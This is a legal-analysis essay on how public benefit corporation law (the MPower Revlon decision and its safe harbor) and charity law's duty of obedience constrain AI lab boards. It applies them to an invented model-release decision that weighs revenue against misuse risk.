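The board approved the outline of the deal on 31 January without promising the funds exclusivity. The two directors Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. The board then appointed a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, and the committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian. Gordian looked for a less dilutive offer. The committee opened the company's records to possible investors on 6 March, with proposals due nine days later. Gordian turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million themselves.

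MPower's chief executive and a lawyer for the company recommended a stockholder vote. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a stockholder vote. Under the agreements, the funds could appoint seven directors, and MPower needed their consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, or hire and fire managers.

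Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued that August. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties, mainly by not searching hard enough for a better deal. They also accused the two funds of helping the committee breach those duties. They did not allege that the deal was bad for the students.

### Why a PBC need not take the highest price

The stockholders relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. When directors sell control of a conventional corporation, *Revlon* requires them to seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders. Courts also examine such sales more closely than ordinary business decisions, because even directors without an obvious conflict may have personal reasons to prefer one buyer. Under this "enhanced scrutiny," courts ask whether the directors acted reasonably.

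MPower's deal was a sale of control, which nobody seriously disputed. The question was whether *Revlon* applied to a PBC at all, and Cook answered it by separating what directors must do from how strictly a court reviews what they did.

*Revlon*'s rule about what directors must do does not bind a PBC's board. A duty to pursue the highest price would contradict section 365(a), which requires directors to weigh price against the other two interests. Strine predicted this in 2014, and Cook quotes his description of *Revlon*, under which "dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered."

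Something like *Revlon* might survive as a rule about how strictly courts review a sale, since the temptations that come with selling a company remain even if its charter names a public benefit. Cook suggested that a court could apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He also cited a different approach from a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and others, in which a court would test whether the board had obtained a reasonable total value but defer to how it divided that value between stockholders and the public.

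Cook did not choose among these approaches, because he thought the safe harbor decided the case. He added that the stockholders would almost certainly also have lost under enhanced scrutiny.

The *Revlon* holding is the most practical part of the decision for a company like Anthropic. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the old rule. He says Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's board can consider who the buyer is. If a careless rival made a huge offer for a careful AI lab, the lab's directors could refuse because of what the rival would do with the lab's models, without having to claim they were holding out for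 more money.

### How the safe harbor ended the case

The stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee failed at least one of the safe harbor's three conditions. They conceded that its members were disinterested, so they could contest only the other two conditions.

The statute does not define "informed." Cook noted that a court might ask whether the directors were grossly negligent, as under the business judgment rule, or apply the stricter test of whether their efforts were unreasonable. The stockholders admitted they could not show gross negligence. Cook held that they also failed the stricter test because they challenged only the search for a better deal. That search concerned their own financial interests, one of the three interests a PBC's board must consider, and they had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two.

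The stockholders later argued in a brief that no balancing had taken place, since no record showed any. Cook rejected this argument because plaintiffs may not add new claims to a complaint through a brief, and because the stockholders had no facts to support this one. They could have used their right as stockholders to inspect the company's books and records before suing, but did not.

For the last condition, Cook treated a decision that nobody of sound judgment would approve as essentially the same as corporate waste. Waste is an extreme standard, since the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave," but MPower had received money it badly needed.

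The claim against the committee therefore failed. The claim against the funds also failed, because they could not have assisted a breach that the law deemed not to have happened. Most protections for directors do not help outsiders in this way. Cook also said that section 365(c) seems to rule out treating a failure to balance as bad faith, although the defendants had not raised the point.

The decision is the first of its kind, but it is narrow. One trial judge ruled on a weak complaint, and the plaintiffs had conceded several of the main points. They were stockholders who thought the board had undervalued their shares, so the case does not show how a court would treat a stockholder claim that a board had neglected the public.

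Two parts of the reasoning could make such a case difficult. Cook wrote that plaintiffs who call directors uninformed must support this "as to the three interests." If that means plaintiffs must show directors were uninformed about all three, a lab's board that studied a launch's revenue in detail but ignored its dangers might count as informed. A milder reading is that plaintiffs must challenge the balancing as a whole. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco seem to read it this way in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Cook did not need to choose between the readings because the MPower complaint failed under both.

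The other difficulty is that the comparison with waste works badly when a company gets revenue and other people bear the danger, because the company has received plenty for what it gave. The comparison fits well enough when a company exchanges stock for cash. The statute's wording could cover a release so reckless that no sensible person would approve it, but a court that asked only about waste would probably miss it.

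### Is the duty too loose to bind?

Critics think that a duty this flexible will not constrain a company when it is needed. Experts in an Associated Press article published by ABC News warn that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." She also worries that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely but wrongly assume that whatever they are building is good for humanity. Gadinis (2026) sees the point of the PBC form but argues in *Berkeley Law professor* that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery."

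The advice that lawyers drew from the MPower case gives these critics some support. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), two Delaware practitioners describe the safe harbor as a statutory business judgment rule and recommend that boards inform themselves about each of the three interests and record this in their minutes. The advice is sensible, and a board that follows it will at least have discussed the public benefit. But a board that had already made its decision for financial reasons could have its lawyers add a paragraph about benefits to humanity, and an outsider reading the minutes might not be able to tell the difference.

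Lori Will objects that directors with several goals can always excuse a choice by pointing to another goal, and her objection applies here too. Cook's decision makes this easier, because a complaint about only one of the interests may not be enough.

Defenders reply that the form was meant to free directors and does. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a PBC's board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is informed and disinterested and has a rational purpose. They have a professional interest in the form, since their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advises PBCs and helped to design Anthropic's trust. But the MPower decision supports their conclusion. It removed the strongest legal pressure to put price first, in a case where stockholders faced losing most of their stake. The duty also has legal force, unlike the words "Don't Be Evil" that Google put in the prospectus for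 its 2004 stock offering.

This reply is strongest for sales of control, where a conventional board may have to accept the highest offer, and weaker for everyday decisions. If a conventional AI company delayed a model for safety reasons, its directors could say that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and the business judgment rule would almost certainly protect them. The PBC form lets directors give the real reason, which helps, especially where safety would be unprofitable even in the long run. But a board already willing to delay the model could usually have done so in a conventional company.

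The public benefit corporation form removes a legal reason to put money first, but it adds no comparable pressure to put the public benefit first. The commercial reasons remain, including competitors, investors and the directors' own stock. Critics and defenders of the form therefore disagree less about the law than about whether directors will use their freedom well, which the statute leaves mostly to whoever chooses the directors.

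A PBC's board can accept the frontier argument on fairly thin evidence, as long as it is informed and has no conflict of interest. It can also reject the argument. If Anthropic's directors concluded that nobody could build advanced AI safely, they would have to consider what stopping would cost stockholders, but the safe harbor would protect a decision to stop on the same terms as a decision to continue.

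## What charity law requires of directors

A charity's directors cannot use profit to justify continuing to sell a product that no longer serves the charity's purpose. Many lawyers call the underlying rule the duty of obedience, meaning obedience to the charity's stated purpose, not to its donors or chief executive.

Whether this is much stricter than a PBC's balancing duty depends on how broadly the charity has worded its purpose and on how courts distinguish a new purpose from a new way of pursuing the existing one.

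### The purpose and the property

A director's duty starts from the purpose clause in the charity's charter. Some of these clauses are so broad that a board could hardly break them. The F.M. Kirby Foundation, for example, operates "exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes," according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Others are narrow. In the New York Supreme Court's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), the charter committed the charity to running a hospital in New York City that would treat short-term acute illnesses and diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, perform plastic surgery, do research, and teach doctors.

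Whatever a charity receives stays committed to its purpose. American courts and regulators enforce the terms of a charitable gift even when they think other terms would do the public more good, as *An Introduction to the Law and Regulation of Non-Profit Organizations* explains. A charity's members also cannot divide its property among themselves. In the California Supreme Court case *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), the state's attorney general sued to put a nonprofit's real estate into a charitable trust after the nonprofit, Medicine Lodge, had dissolved and given the property to its members.

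A charity can lose its property for abandoning its purpose. A California trial court found that the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society had repudiated its charitable trust, and appointed the Historical Society of Southern California as trustee of everything the Pioneer Society held. The California Supreme Court heard the appeal.

### How a charity changes its purpose

A charity's purpose can become obsolete, for example if the disease it treats disappears, but its directors cannot simply choose another. Under the doctrine of cy pres (from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible"), a court can redirect charitable property to a new purpose, traditionally only after finding that the old one has become impossible, impractical or illegal. The new purpose must be close to the old one, so the money might go to treating a related disease but not to an unrelated cause such as opera.

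Cy pres developed in the law of trusts, in which a donor sets the terms and trustees carry them out. A charitable corporation can also change its purposes by amending its charter. Nonprofit law has tended to give boards broad power to redefine their charities' purposes and to spend money on the new ones, except for gifts that donors restricted. Brody (2004) writes in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* that the policy of honoring donors' restrictions may compete with that of governing a charity sensibly.

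It is hard to determine whether an amendment to a charity's purpose applies to property the charity already holds. If it does, a board can raise money for one cause and then spend it on another. If it does not, the amendment applies only to money received later, and the board needs a court's permission to use existing property for the new purpose.

States answer this differently. At the time of the hospital case, New York required a charity to get a judge's approval before selling all or nearly all of its assets. Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations* (2012) explains that one section of the state's ordinary corporation statute works as a "translator," specifying which provisions apply to corporations without stock. Delaware's judges have therefore had to work out how rules written for stockholders apply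 to organizations without stockholders.

### Why serving the public is not enough

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court gave the clearest statement that a charity must keep to its own purpose. The college had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopathy is a branch of medicine that emphasizes muscles and bones, manual treatment and the body's capacity to heal itself. California gave osteopaths the same license as other physicians.

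In 1961 most of the college's trustees decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. They applied for accreditation from the conventional profession, dropped "osteopathic" from the college's name, and agreed to help remove the distinction between osteopathic and conventional doctors in California. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The three said the college had more than $1.5 million in assets and had raised donations, scholarships and research grants by presenting itself as a school of osteopathy.

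California's attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act, because the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest." The court called this test "clearly incorrect." Justice Traynor wrote that a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, and that "the trust is not fulfilled merely by applying the assets in the public interest."

The charter described an osteopathic college that would teach "all branches of learning" related to health, and the majority trustees could reasonably argue that this included conventional medicine. Traynor agreed that the college could teach it, but only as far as it helped to train osteopaths. The same lecture on surgery could therefore be within the college's purpose or outside it, depending on the kind of doctor the school was trying to produce. Whether the new curriculum went beyond that purpose was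 a question of fact for a trial.

The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the complaint was true. It also set aside the possibility of changing the purpose through cy pres. But its main point doesn't depend on the facts about osteopathy. Suppose a charity for AI safety research sells a popular translation app. It could defend the app by showing that the income pays for research, but not by showing that millions of people find it useful, because translation is not the charity's purpose.

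### A hospital worth more as real estate

The New York hospital case has the most detailed account of what the duty of obedience requires of a board. Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, founded in 1869, was one of the country's leading specialty hospitals. By the late 1990s it was in financial trouble because insurers were paying less and fewer patients stayed overnight. Its finance chief forecast a loss of $3.4 million to $6.4 million for 1999.

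In January 1999, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center offered to buy the hospital's buildings on the Upper East Side of Manhattan. The hospital's board hired an investment bank, Shattuck Hammond, to advise it on its options and agreed to pay the bank 1% of the value of any deal. The bank reported that the hospital had no value as a business but that its real estate was very valuable. In February, five weeks after seeing the forecasts, the directors voted to sell.

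In May they accepted $41 million for the site from Sloan Kettering and a property developer, although an appraiser had valued it at $46 million to $55 million. They planned to close the hospital and spend the money on diagnostic and treatment clinics in poor neighborhoods of New York. They had already ended the hospital's training program for young doctors.

A return to an "original mission of serving the poor" first appears in the minutes two months after the first vote to sell. Nobody had studied whether the clinics were needed or could cover their costs. When state health officials asked for a business plan, the board hired consultants to write one that supported the decision.

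Meanwhile, two other hospital groups offered to keep the hospital open. Continuum Health Partners would have covered the hospital's losses for five years and invested up to $15 million, but its offer required the directors to resign, which may have hurt its chances. Lenox Hill would have put in at least $3 million a year for at least ten years. The board's side kept asking both groups whether they wanted to bid for the real estate.

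The sale needed a judge's approval, and the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed it. Robert Pigott, a lawyer in his office, argued that selling would needlessly abandon the hospital's historic mission, according to the medical news outlet Healio (2000). After a 13-day hearing, Justice Bernard Fried of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to approve the sale.

The statute required fair terms and a sale that would promote the charity's purposes, and Fried found that the sale met neither requirement. The price left out the value of a working hospital with a famous name, and the clinics were a "new and fundamentally different corporate purpose." The hospital's lawyers had pointed out that state health law counts a treatment clinic as a kind of hospital. Fried called this "sophistry" and noted that the board had authorized a charter amendment to cover the clinics.

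Fried based the second finding on the duty of obedience. Directors must first try to preserve the original mission, and may turn away from it only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort." This board instead learned how much the land would sell for, decided to sell, and then looked for a purpose that the money could serve. He also thought the directors had confused saving the hospital with saving the board.

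Fried quickly dismissed one argument that is important for AI labs. Sloan Kettering wanted the main building for a breast cancer center, which he agreed would be extremely worthwhile. But he was deciding whether the seller would use the proceeds for its own purposes, so he did not count the good that the buyer might do.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. It comes from one trial judge applying a statute that made the hospital prove its case, whereas in most disputes the challenger has to prove that directors did wrong. The board's process was also so poor that the case doesn't show how Fried would have treated careful directors who could not keep the hospital open, though he accepted that giving up a mission may sometimes be appropriate.

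### How far Delaware defers to a charity's board

*Oberly v. Kirby* is less demanding, and it is the more important case for OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation.

The Kirby Foundation's main asset was a 15% stake in Alleghany, a company chaired by the founder's grandson Fred Kirby, who also ran the foundation. Tax law was about to penalize the foundation for holding so much of one company. In 1985 the foundation swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors, Fred and his three siblings, held large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they had a personal interest in the other side of the deal.

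The siblings later fell out. Fred replaced the other three on the board with his wife and children, and the three sued. Delaware's attorney general joined the case and also challenged the swap, arguing that the court should judge it under trust law, which nearly forbids trustees to deal with themselves.

The Delaware Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the founder of a charitable trust binds the money with detailed conditions, while the founder of a charitable corporation gives the money "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes" and accepts the more flexible rules of corporate law. The quotation comes from the court's earlier decision on appeal from the Court of Chancery's *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1962), a dispute over one charity's grant of 55% of its assets to another.

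The directors had a conflict of interest, so corporate law required them to show that the swap was entirely fair. The court found that it was, because the foundation had received the market price for its shares when any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount. For decisions without such a conflict, the court gave a charity's directors the same deference that company directors get under the business judgment rule.

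But the court added a duty that business directors do not have. Those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." An action that posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would be outside the charity's powers. Approval by independent directors would not make it valid, and a judge would examine their approval more closely than in a business corporation.

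The court did not have to apply this special duty to a hard case. The foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million while Fred ran it, and its annual giving from $200,000 to $8 million. No one could identify any charitable work that had suffered. The decision therefore establishes that a Delaware charity's directors owe an extra duty to its purpose, but gives little guidance on what would breach that duty.

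### Is obedience a separate duty?

Neither the Delaware court in *Oberly* nor the California court in *Holt* used the phrase "duty of obedience." Scholars all accept that directors must serve the charity's purpose, but they disagree about whether to treat this as a third duty alongside care and loyalty.

Atkinson (2008) makes the strongest claim for obedience. In *Obedience as the Foundation of Fiduciary Duty*, he argues that it is the most basic of the three duties and that care and loyalty rest on it. This makes some sense, since directors cannot carry out a task carefully or loyally until they know what it is. But Atkinson distinguishes a strong form of the duty from a weak one, and in a related working paper, *Rediscovering the Duty of Obedience*, he does not think the strong form is justified for charities.

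Sugin (2007), in *Resisting the Corporatization of Nonprofit Governance*, also defends a distinct duty of obedience but wants to transform it into one of "fidelity." At the time, reformers were borrowing controls such as audit committees from business law. She thinks these controls help against theft, excessive pay and bad bookkeeping. But a charity could pass every audit and still drift from its mission. *Searching for Trust in the Not-for-Profit Boardroom* (2003) likewise treats obedience as something corporate law handles badly, and looks to board norms, which no court enforces, to fill the gap.

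The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts, instead treats obedience to a charity's purposes as part of the duty of loyalty. An early draft of its work on nonprofits expressly avoided the term "duty of obedience," according to *Nonprofit Governance*. Under the duty of loyalty in the final version, a Restatement, directors must act in good faith and in what they believe to be the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes," as quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*. That belief must also be objectively reasonable. Directors owe the duty to the purposes themselves because a charity usually has no identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce it.

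Faul and Kumaran (2026), in *Unruly Boards*, would also drop obedience as a separate duty, calling it impractical and largely redundant. They agree with Atkinson that obedience is fundamental, and conclude that it should therefore be kept as a principle underlying the other duties rather than listed as one of them.

*Holt* is a good test of whether the label matters. Nobody had to show that the college's trustees were careless or selfish. They may have studied the question thoroughly and sincerely believed that California would be better off with one medical profession. If care means only being informed and loyalty means only being unselfish, they breached neither duty, and we need a third to explain why they could still lose. The Restatement avoids the need for a third duty by redefining loyalty as loyalty to the charity's purpose, which trustees cannot replace with one they prefer, however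 unselfish they are.

The same conduct is a breach under both approaches, so the label probably matters less than the amount of scholarship on it suggests. The label could still affect damages, because a Delaware charter cannot protect a director from paying them if a court treats abandoning the purpose as disloyal.

The states differ more on how closely a charitable corporation resembles a trust. The American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* sets out, as far as possible, a single law for charities whatever their legal form. California comes close to that position, because under *Holt* the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations too. Delaware law distinguishes more firmly between trusts and corporations. Under *Oberly*, a charity's directors have the flexibility of corporate law because the founder chose a corporation, but they also owe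 the special duty to the charity's goals. OpenAI's nonprofit has to consider both approaches, because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California.

### How much stricter is charity law?

Charity law is stricter than public benefit corporation law about the purposes an organization may serve. If governments offered to pay for all of a lab's safety research, including the training of frontier models, the lab would no longer need to sell products to raise capital for that research. A charity whose purpose was safety research would then need another way to connect its sales to that purpose, whereas a public benefit corporation could keep selling because the business was profitable.

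A charity also cannot treat its own survival as an end in itself. The Restatement notes that the best way to serve a charity's purposes may be to dissolve it and give its assets to another charity with similar ones, an outcome few businesses would regard as success. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI is consistent with this rule. For a charity, such a promise may only restate an existing duty, if helping the rival really were the better way to serve its purpose.

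The law is much less strict about means. A charity may charge for its services, borrow, invest and hire expensive staff, and under *Oberly*, courts should not second-guess facially valid decisions of this kind. Most premises of the frontier argument concern means, such as whether safety research needs the newest models and whether a lab has to lead to influence its rivals. Courts leave such practical judgments to boards.

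Risk is harder to classify. A dangerous product could threaten the purpose itself, and under *Oberly* a court could intervene if the threat were "palpable and identifiable." This test works better for a charity about to gamble away its endowment than for an AI lab, because experts disagree so widely about the danger that a judge might well find the threat neither palpable nor identifiable and leave the decision to the directors.

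The Restatement's test would be more demanding than a PBC's safe harbor, because the directors' belief that a release served the charity's purpose would have to be objectively reasonable. But a Restatement doesn't bind a court until that court adopts it.

The wording of the purpose may matter more than any of these standards. The rule in *Holt* works because osteopathy and the public interest are different. OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is hard to distinguish from the public interest. A board with that mission can defend opposite choices as ways to benefit humanity, including free or expensive chatbots, open publication or secrecy, and speed or delay. In *Holt*, the attorney general wrongly asked whether the change would harm the public, but under OpenAI's mission that would be close to the right question.

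The mission does rule some things out. It concerns AGI, so the charity could not sell everything and build hospitals, however much good they did. "All of humanity" is also hard to reconcile with a plan that enriches a few people and leaves everyone else to bear the danger. A court can also look beyond the mission's wording. The *Holt* complaint relied on what the college had told donors for decades, as well as on its charter. If a lab had raised money by promising caution, a judge might interpret its purpose in light of that promise.

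A charity's duty is therefore much stricter than a PBC's about whose interests count, but only somewhat stricter about how much danger a board may accept. The board has more discretion over how much danger to accept when the charity's purpose is broader.

### When a new means becomes a new purpose

The New York hospital had changed its methods repeatedly before 1999. In 1993 it gave up beds and added six operating rooms for same-day surgery. In 1995 it opened an outpatient center in Harlem, and it later won approval for another in Brooklyn. It had also considered selling or leasing one of its three buildings. Fried described these steps as an attempt to cope with changes in medicine and did not call any of them a departure from the mission.

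Lenox Hill's offer would have gone further by moving two of the three buildings, worth roughly $17 million to $20 million, to a new foundation run by the existing directors, while the hospital continued in the third. Fried still counted this among the proposals that would have preserved the mission.

The board's plan was different because it would have replaced the central work with an activity that had supported it. The Harlem center already treated outpatients and sent those who needed surgery to the main hospital. Under the plan, it would have kept treating outpatients but would have had no hospital of its own to send surgical patients to.

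The court in *Oberly* applied a similar test. Fred Kirby's opponents argued that the stock swap was a sale of substantially all the foundation's assets, which would have needed its members' approval. Alleghany stock made up 80% of those assets, but the court disagreed because the foundation's work was to hold investments and give away the profits, and it could do that equally well with American Express shares. The size of a transaction therefore matters less than whether the charity can carry on the same work afterward.

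The wording of the charter also affects whether a change counts as a new means or a new purpose. The hospital's charter specified running a hospital, which made that method part of the purpose. If it had said only that the charity would improve the health of New Yorkers' eyes, ears and throats, the clinics might have counted as a new means. A charity that leaves methods out of its charter, as lawyers advise PBCs to do, has less protection from its own board.

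OpenAI's mission names no method, so a court would have to rely more on the board's conduct. For example, a nonprofit lab might sell access to its models plainly as a means of paying for safety research. Investors then offer far more money if products come first. The research gets a shrinking share of the staff and computing power, and the board begins to describe cheap, widely available AI as the benefit that the charity exists to provide. Each step might be defensible, and the wording of the mission would never change, but selling access would have become the lab's central work.

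Under Fried's approach, a court would look at the order of events. If the directors first concluded, after real study, that selling AI widely would serve the mission better than research could, the investors' money would be a means of acting on that conclusion. If the offer came first and the directors gave a new account of the mission afterward, the lab would look much like the hospital. A court would also ask whether the board had seriously considered any plan that kept research at the center, and whether its advisers stood to earn a fee from the deal.

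Such an inquiry depends on honest records. In December 1998, twenty of the hospital's doctors spoke at a board meeting about how the hospital was run. The board's secretary, a corporate lawyer, summarized their remarks in one page of minutes. He testified that a corporate lawyer learns to keep minutes "sanitized." The staff's notes of the meeting ran to 26 single-spaced pages, and the hospital produced them only after a court order.

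## One release decision under four duties

This decision and its numbers are invented. A lab has finished a new AI model and can release it now or in three months. Waiting would cost $1 billion a month in revenue. Engineers would use the time to improve the filters that block dangerous requests. The board estimates that this would lower the chance of a grave misuse incident, such as a terrorist attack planned with the model's help, from 2% to 1%. The estimate covers only the lab's own model. A rival will release a similar model in two months whatever the lab does.

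The $1 billion a month in revenue at stake would be less than a fifth of Anthropic's sales, which were $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Suppose the directors have no personal stake in the outcome, and the lab's stated purpose, if it has one, is to ensure that advanced AI is safe and benefits humanity.

### A conventional corporation

To this board, the victims of an attack matter only as potential lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

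The delay costs $3 billion in revenue and lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point. Based on lost revenue, it pays for itself if an incident would cost the company more than $300 billion. The break-even point falls to $33 billion if we count lost profit instead, because $3 billion in sales yields $330 million at the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic. The right figure is probably in between, because the lab has already paid to train the model and a delay would save only the cost of serving customers.

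Neither figure includes harm that the company would not pay for. If an attack killed 100,000 people and bankrupted the lab, stockholders would lose only the value of their shares, so any further damage would not affect the calculation.

The board may lawfully choose either date. Its minutes should record the misuse estimate, the cost of an incident to the company, and the rival's launch date. A delay would be open to challenge if the directors recorded that they chose it for humanity's sake even though they expected stockholders to lose by it even in the long run, so a competent lawyer would keep such a statement out of the minutes.

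No board may break the law for profit, so the directors could not release now if doing so broke a safety law. California's AI safety law, SB 53, can penalize a lab for failing to follow its own published safety framework, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If the lab's framework required the better filters, the directors would have to wait for them under any of the four duties.

### A PBC that balances

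A PBC's board weighs the harm to victims for its own sake, along with the customers' interest in getting a useful tool three months sooner and the stockholders' $3 billion. If the board thought an incident would do $1 trillion of damage to the world, the delay would avert an expected $10 billion of harm and cost stockholders $3 billion, and a board that simply added up costs and benefits would wait.

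However, the balancing duty does not require this calculation. The directors could decide that the estimate is shaky, that the rival's model is coming anyway, and that the revenue is worth the added risk. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warn that Delaware law "permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose." They were discussing OpenAI's revised restructuring plan, under which the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors, but the quote fairly describes the safe harbor.

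The directors could also wait. The MPower case concerned a sale of control, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) says it confirms that a PBC's directors have no overriding obligation in any setting to maximize stockholder value.

The court did not require minutes to discuss each of the three interests separately, although lawyers advise doing so. Glover and Korn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) adds that the quality of the discussion will matter more than formal references to each interest. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) likewise warns boards not to treat the case as permission to abandon process. This lab's minutes should therefore include the basis for the misuse estimate,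 the revenue forecast, who would gain or lose from each release date, and a substantive discussion of the public benefit.

The directors would lose the safe harbor if nobody had shown them the misuse estimate, or if their bonuses depended on launching this quarter. They would also lose it if no sensible person could approve the decision, but many sensible people could approve either date on these facts.

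The directors hardly need the frontier argument here. The board could record in its minutes that it accepted one more percentage point of risk in return for $3 billion, and the safe harbor would probably still apply. Directors might cite the argument to show that they had considered the public benefit, but their decision would be lawful even if the argument were wrong. They also have little legal reason to disguise a financial motive, because they are allowed to have one, though they might hide it out of concern for how customers, employees and the press would react.

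### A PBC under a mission-only rule

Suppose instead that the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, as OpenAI's does. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI specifies that directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" on these issues. Directors could then no longer count the $3 billion as a return to investors.

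The directors must first decide whether the launch date is a safety issue. It seems to be one, because the reason for waiting is a misuse estimate. But the directors could treat only the filters as a safety issue, find that they meet an internal standard, and then treat the date as a commercial matter. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security." A narrow interpretation would let the directors consider profit again without openly breaking the rule.

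If the board accepts that the rule applies, it can still consider the following reasons for releasing now:

- **Money for safety work.** Suppose the lab spends 5% of its revenue on safety research. The delay would then cost that research $150 million, not $3 billion. If the lab has billions in the bank, it could spend the $150 million anyway. The full loss would matter only if it threatened the lab's ability to carry on its work.
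- **Influence on the rival.** Suppose the rival's weaker filters give its model a 4% chance of causing a grave incident. If launching first would push the rival to improve them and reduce that to 2.5%, releasing now would prevent more risk than it added. If the chance fell only to 3.5%, releasing now would add more than it prevented.
- **Earlier access.** People would get the model's benefits sooner, which is part of a mission to benefit humanity. But the rival's similar model arrives in two months, so many of them would gain about two months of use rather than three.

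The influence estimate should include only the influence the lab would lose by waiting. Amodei says in a footnote to his November essay that a lab that is not in the lead can still improve its rivals' practices, though less powerfully. A lab that launched a month after its rival would therefore keep some of its influence.

The rival's launch also weakens the case for delay, because attackers could switch to the rival's model. A conventional board could mostly ignore this, since its company would not be liable for the rival's model. A board that may consider only the mission has to estimate the danger from both models together.

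A common argument for release applies poorly here because better filters would make this lab's model harder to misuse even if no other lab changed anything. The argument, made in a report summarized by Fudan University, is that a lab which stops development alone will fall behind without achieving its wider safety goals. That may be true of a general pause.

Either date can be lawful if the directors honestly choose it to serve the mission. The minutes should record whether they treated the date as a safety issue and why, and how they expected the revenue or the lead to serve the mission. They would break the rule if they released now to support the share price or satisfy an investor.

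### A charity

A charity's directors would weigh the same reasons, but they could not avoid the duty by calling the launch date commercial, because they must serve the charity's purpose in every decision. The California memorandum requires the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to act with loyalty and care and "in support and furtherance of the Mission."

The directors also have to ask whether their own lab needs to be ahead. If the rival is just as careful, falling a month behind may do almost no harm to the charity's purpose. The minutes should show that the directors considered this and looked at less risky ways to get the same benefits, such as releasing the model only to vetted users. They should also show that the directors discussed the purpose before choosing the release date. The New York hospital's board failed to discuss its purpose first when it sold its buildings.

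A Delaware court would probably not overturn a well-documented decision, whichever date the board chose, because experts could reasonably dispute the difference between 1% and 2%. Under the American Law Institute's stricter test of objective reasonableness, an untested belief about influencing rivals might not be enough.

| Duty | How the $3 billion counts | Releasing now would breach it if | Delaying would breach it if |
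|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional corporation | As a gain for stockholders | The directors knew that it broke the law, or were grossly careless | The directors knowingly sacrificed stockholders' long-term interests |
| PBC that balances | As one of three interests | The directors ignored the public benefit or the people affected | The directors ignored stockholders' financial interests |
| PBC under a mission-only rule | Only as a means to the mission | The directors counted the return to stockholders | The directors had a reason outside the mission, such as helping a business partner |
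| Charity | Only as a means to the purpose | The aim was to enrich investors or staff | The delay wasted the charity's assets with no plausible gain for its purpose |

### When the frontier argument has to carry the decision

The four boards could all release the model on the same day, but they would need different justifications. The conventional board can cite the revenue alone, and the balancing board can do nearly the same once it has considered the other interests. A board under a mission-only rule or charity law must also justify seeking the revenue. It can use the frontier argument, which is that the money, or the lead over rivals, will make AI safer. Unless early access is valuable enough to justify the release alone, the board's whole case depends on that claim.

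The claim also has to be true of this particular release. Even if a board is right that safety research requires frontier models and that frontier models cost billions of dollars, it may be wrong to release this model three months early. The lab's researchers could still study the model if the board waited.

A balancing board can admit that it wants the $3 billion, but a board that may consider only the mission has a legal motive to make the frontier argument whether or not it believes it. When a board under one of the stricter duties makes the argument, that is therefore weaker evidence that the board believes it.

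### Telling a sincere argument from a pretext

The lab's spending is the easiest thing to check. If directors say that sales pay for safety, an investigator can ask how much the last few billion dollars of revenue added to safety research. Total safety spending is a poor guide because a growing company spends more on nearly everything. The directors' claim would be weaker if the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety fell as revenue rose, or if safety projects went without resources while the lab had cash to spare.

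Donations are weaker evidence. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic has promised to put at least 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and the founders say they will give away 80% of what they own. These are large commitments, but the owners of any profitable company could make them, and they do not show that selling frontier AI makes it safer.

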